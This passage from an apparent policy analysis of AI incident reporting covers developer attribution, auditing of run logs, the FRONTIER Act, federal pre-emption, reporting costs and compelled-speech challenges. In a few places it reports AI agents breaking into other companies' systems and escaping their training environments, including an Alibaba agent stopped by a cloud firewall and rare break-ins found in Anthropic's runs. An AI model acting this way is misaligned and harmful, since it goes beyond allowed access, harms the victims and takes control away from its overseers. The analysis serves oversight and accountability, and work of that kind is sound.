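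GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer. OpenAI found the connection only a week after Hugging Face shut out its attacker in July. If developers had to register the network addresses they use for tests, a victim could look up the owner of suspicious traffic within minutes. A register wouldn't help in every case, because an agent that has taken over somebody else's account could still appear to come from elsewhere. Cloud companies can also help. The same reader of Accascina's essay describes an agent's escape at the Chinese company Alibaba that a cloud firewall caught before the training team realised its own agent was responsible.

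An auditor could look for incidents that a developer has missed or concealed. Reading a random sample of runs would probably miss break-ins, because they are so rare. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins, so an auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding one. It would be better to read the runs that triggered alerts and to test the alarm system by planting harmless imitation incidents in the logs. If the developer's monitors found only 12 of 20 imitations, its claim to have had no incidents would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

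The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they comply with their safety frameworks. Developers would choose and pay the auditor, although the payment could not depend on the result. Auditors who want to be hired again may still be lenient. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the organisations that assess the very largest developers remain independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

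GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and CSET would create a permanent agency to carry them out. The EU does not require such investigations or make developers share their lessons with the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act's office could receive reports but could not demand documents to follow them up. Moran's bill allows subpoenas, but mainly to check whether a developer has complied with the reporting law, not to find out why its model misbehaved.

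The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the same commentary recounts, is a reason to establish an investigator by statute. The US government created the board in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions. It published a valuable report on a break-in at Microsoft, but it could not compel evidence, and no law guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 its own department dissolved it in the middle of an investigation.

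Employees may be the only witnesses when a manager relaxes a safeguard or decides not to report something. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, particularly those responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees the same problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Many of the warnings discussed here would not be evidence of illegal acts. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections that were later dropped. An employee could still use the bill's public reporting channel, but the employer might then fire them. Baker Botts says Anthropic's draft includes whistleblower protection.

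Finally, GovAI would require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that the repairs are made, and share the lessons. The best argument for this step is Three Mile Island, where a known lesson never reached the operators.

### Federal pre-emption

Overlapping reporting laws can waste effort. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The FRONTIER Act would largely replace state rules on incident reporting, audits and disclosure of catastrophic risks. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Peters defends uniform standards over a collection of state laws. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on "new" state obligations but also names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the effect on those laws depends on the final wording.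 Anthropic's draft bill would also override state reporting rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that Democrats have largely resisted weakening state safeguards.

For incident reports, the case for pre-emption is currently weak because the three state laws list nearly the same events, and a developer can meet all their deadlines by following the strictest. A common form filed in one place would remove most of the duplication while still letting states ask for more. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works this way for oil spills and railway accidents, passing each report to the agencies that need it. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this idea, since it would let state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

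Pre-emption would also make developers' reports depend on an untested federal office. The Canary Institute points out that the under secretary who receives them would have no fixed term or dedicated budget, and could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. The institute also warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might remain in force, leaving no reporting law. Courts do not automatically keep the rest of a statute when they strike down part of it, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that ends the ban if the duties are struck down.

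### Cost, secrets and security

Industry objections to an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act focused on audits and data sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Reporting incidents should cost much less. If a report took 500 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, it would cost $100,000, and 240 reports a year across the industry would cost $24 million. For comparison, a single developer comes under Anthropic's framework if it spends $1 billion a year on AI research. Requiring a report for every failed attempt by an agent could cost far more, which is another reason to accept periodic counts of failed attempts instead.

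Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict publication but not to withhold information from the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could black out sensitive passages in the documents they publish but would have to give the under secretary the full text. Moran's bill would exempt reports from federal and state public records laws and require other agencies that received the information to protect it in the same way.

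The authority may have to delay publishing lessons about weaknesses that haven't been fixed, but it could set a release date, for example 90 days after the report, and require a written reason for any extension. Without a deadline, lessons could easily be withheld as security risks when they are only embarrassing.

### Compelled speech

American developers could challenge a reporting law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this made the companies express views on controversial political questions. California later agreed not to enforce the requirement. Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice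 v. Bonta*, the same court had objected to a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court objected even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public.

These rulings threaten some AI reporting requirements more than others. Courts are usually more lenient when the government requires companies to disclose plain facts about their products. An agent's entry into another company's system on 11 July is a fact, but whether it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is a judgement, and a developer might argue that the state cannot force it to express one. Duties to write risk assessments or justify a changed framework are more vulnerable to this argument than duties to report events. Lawmakers can reduce this legal risk by basing the reporting trigger on observable actions, which would also make evasion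 harder. AI reports also differ from the social media reports because they mostly concern what a company's own software did, not which opinions it allows other people to publish.

### Open models and companies that use agents

Even a well-enforced reporting duty on frontier developers would miss many incidents. The developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, usually cannot see what others do with it. If the University of Toronto's AI-powered worm had been used in a real attack, no frontier developer would have had a log of it. A bank that builds its own payment agent from a commercial model may also know much more about a failure than the model's developer does.

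Each reporting duty should fall on whoever can see the event. Requiring every business that uses an agent to follow frontier rules would be excessive. A cloud company could report a large attack from its servers, and a bank could report unauthorised payments to the regulator that already supervises it. Victims and ordinary users need a simple public channel, but it will not reach most of them on its own. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 per cent told a government agency. Companies that sell AI services should therefore have to accept complaints and pass on the serious ones.
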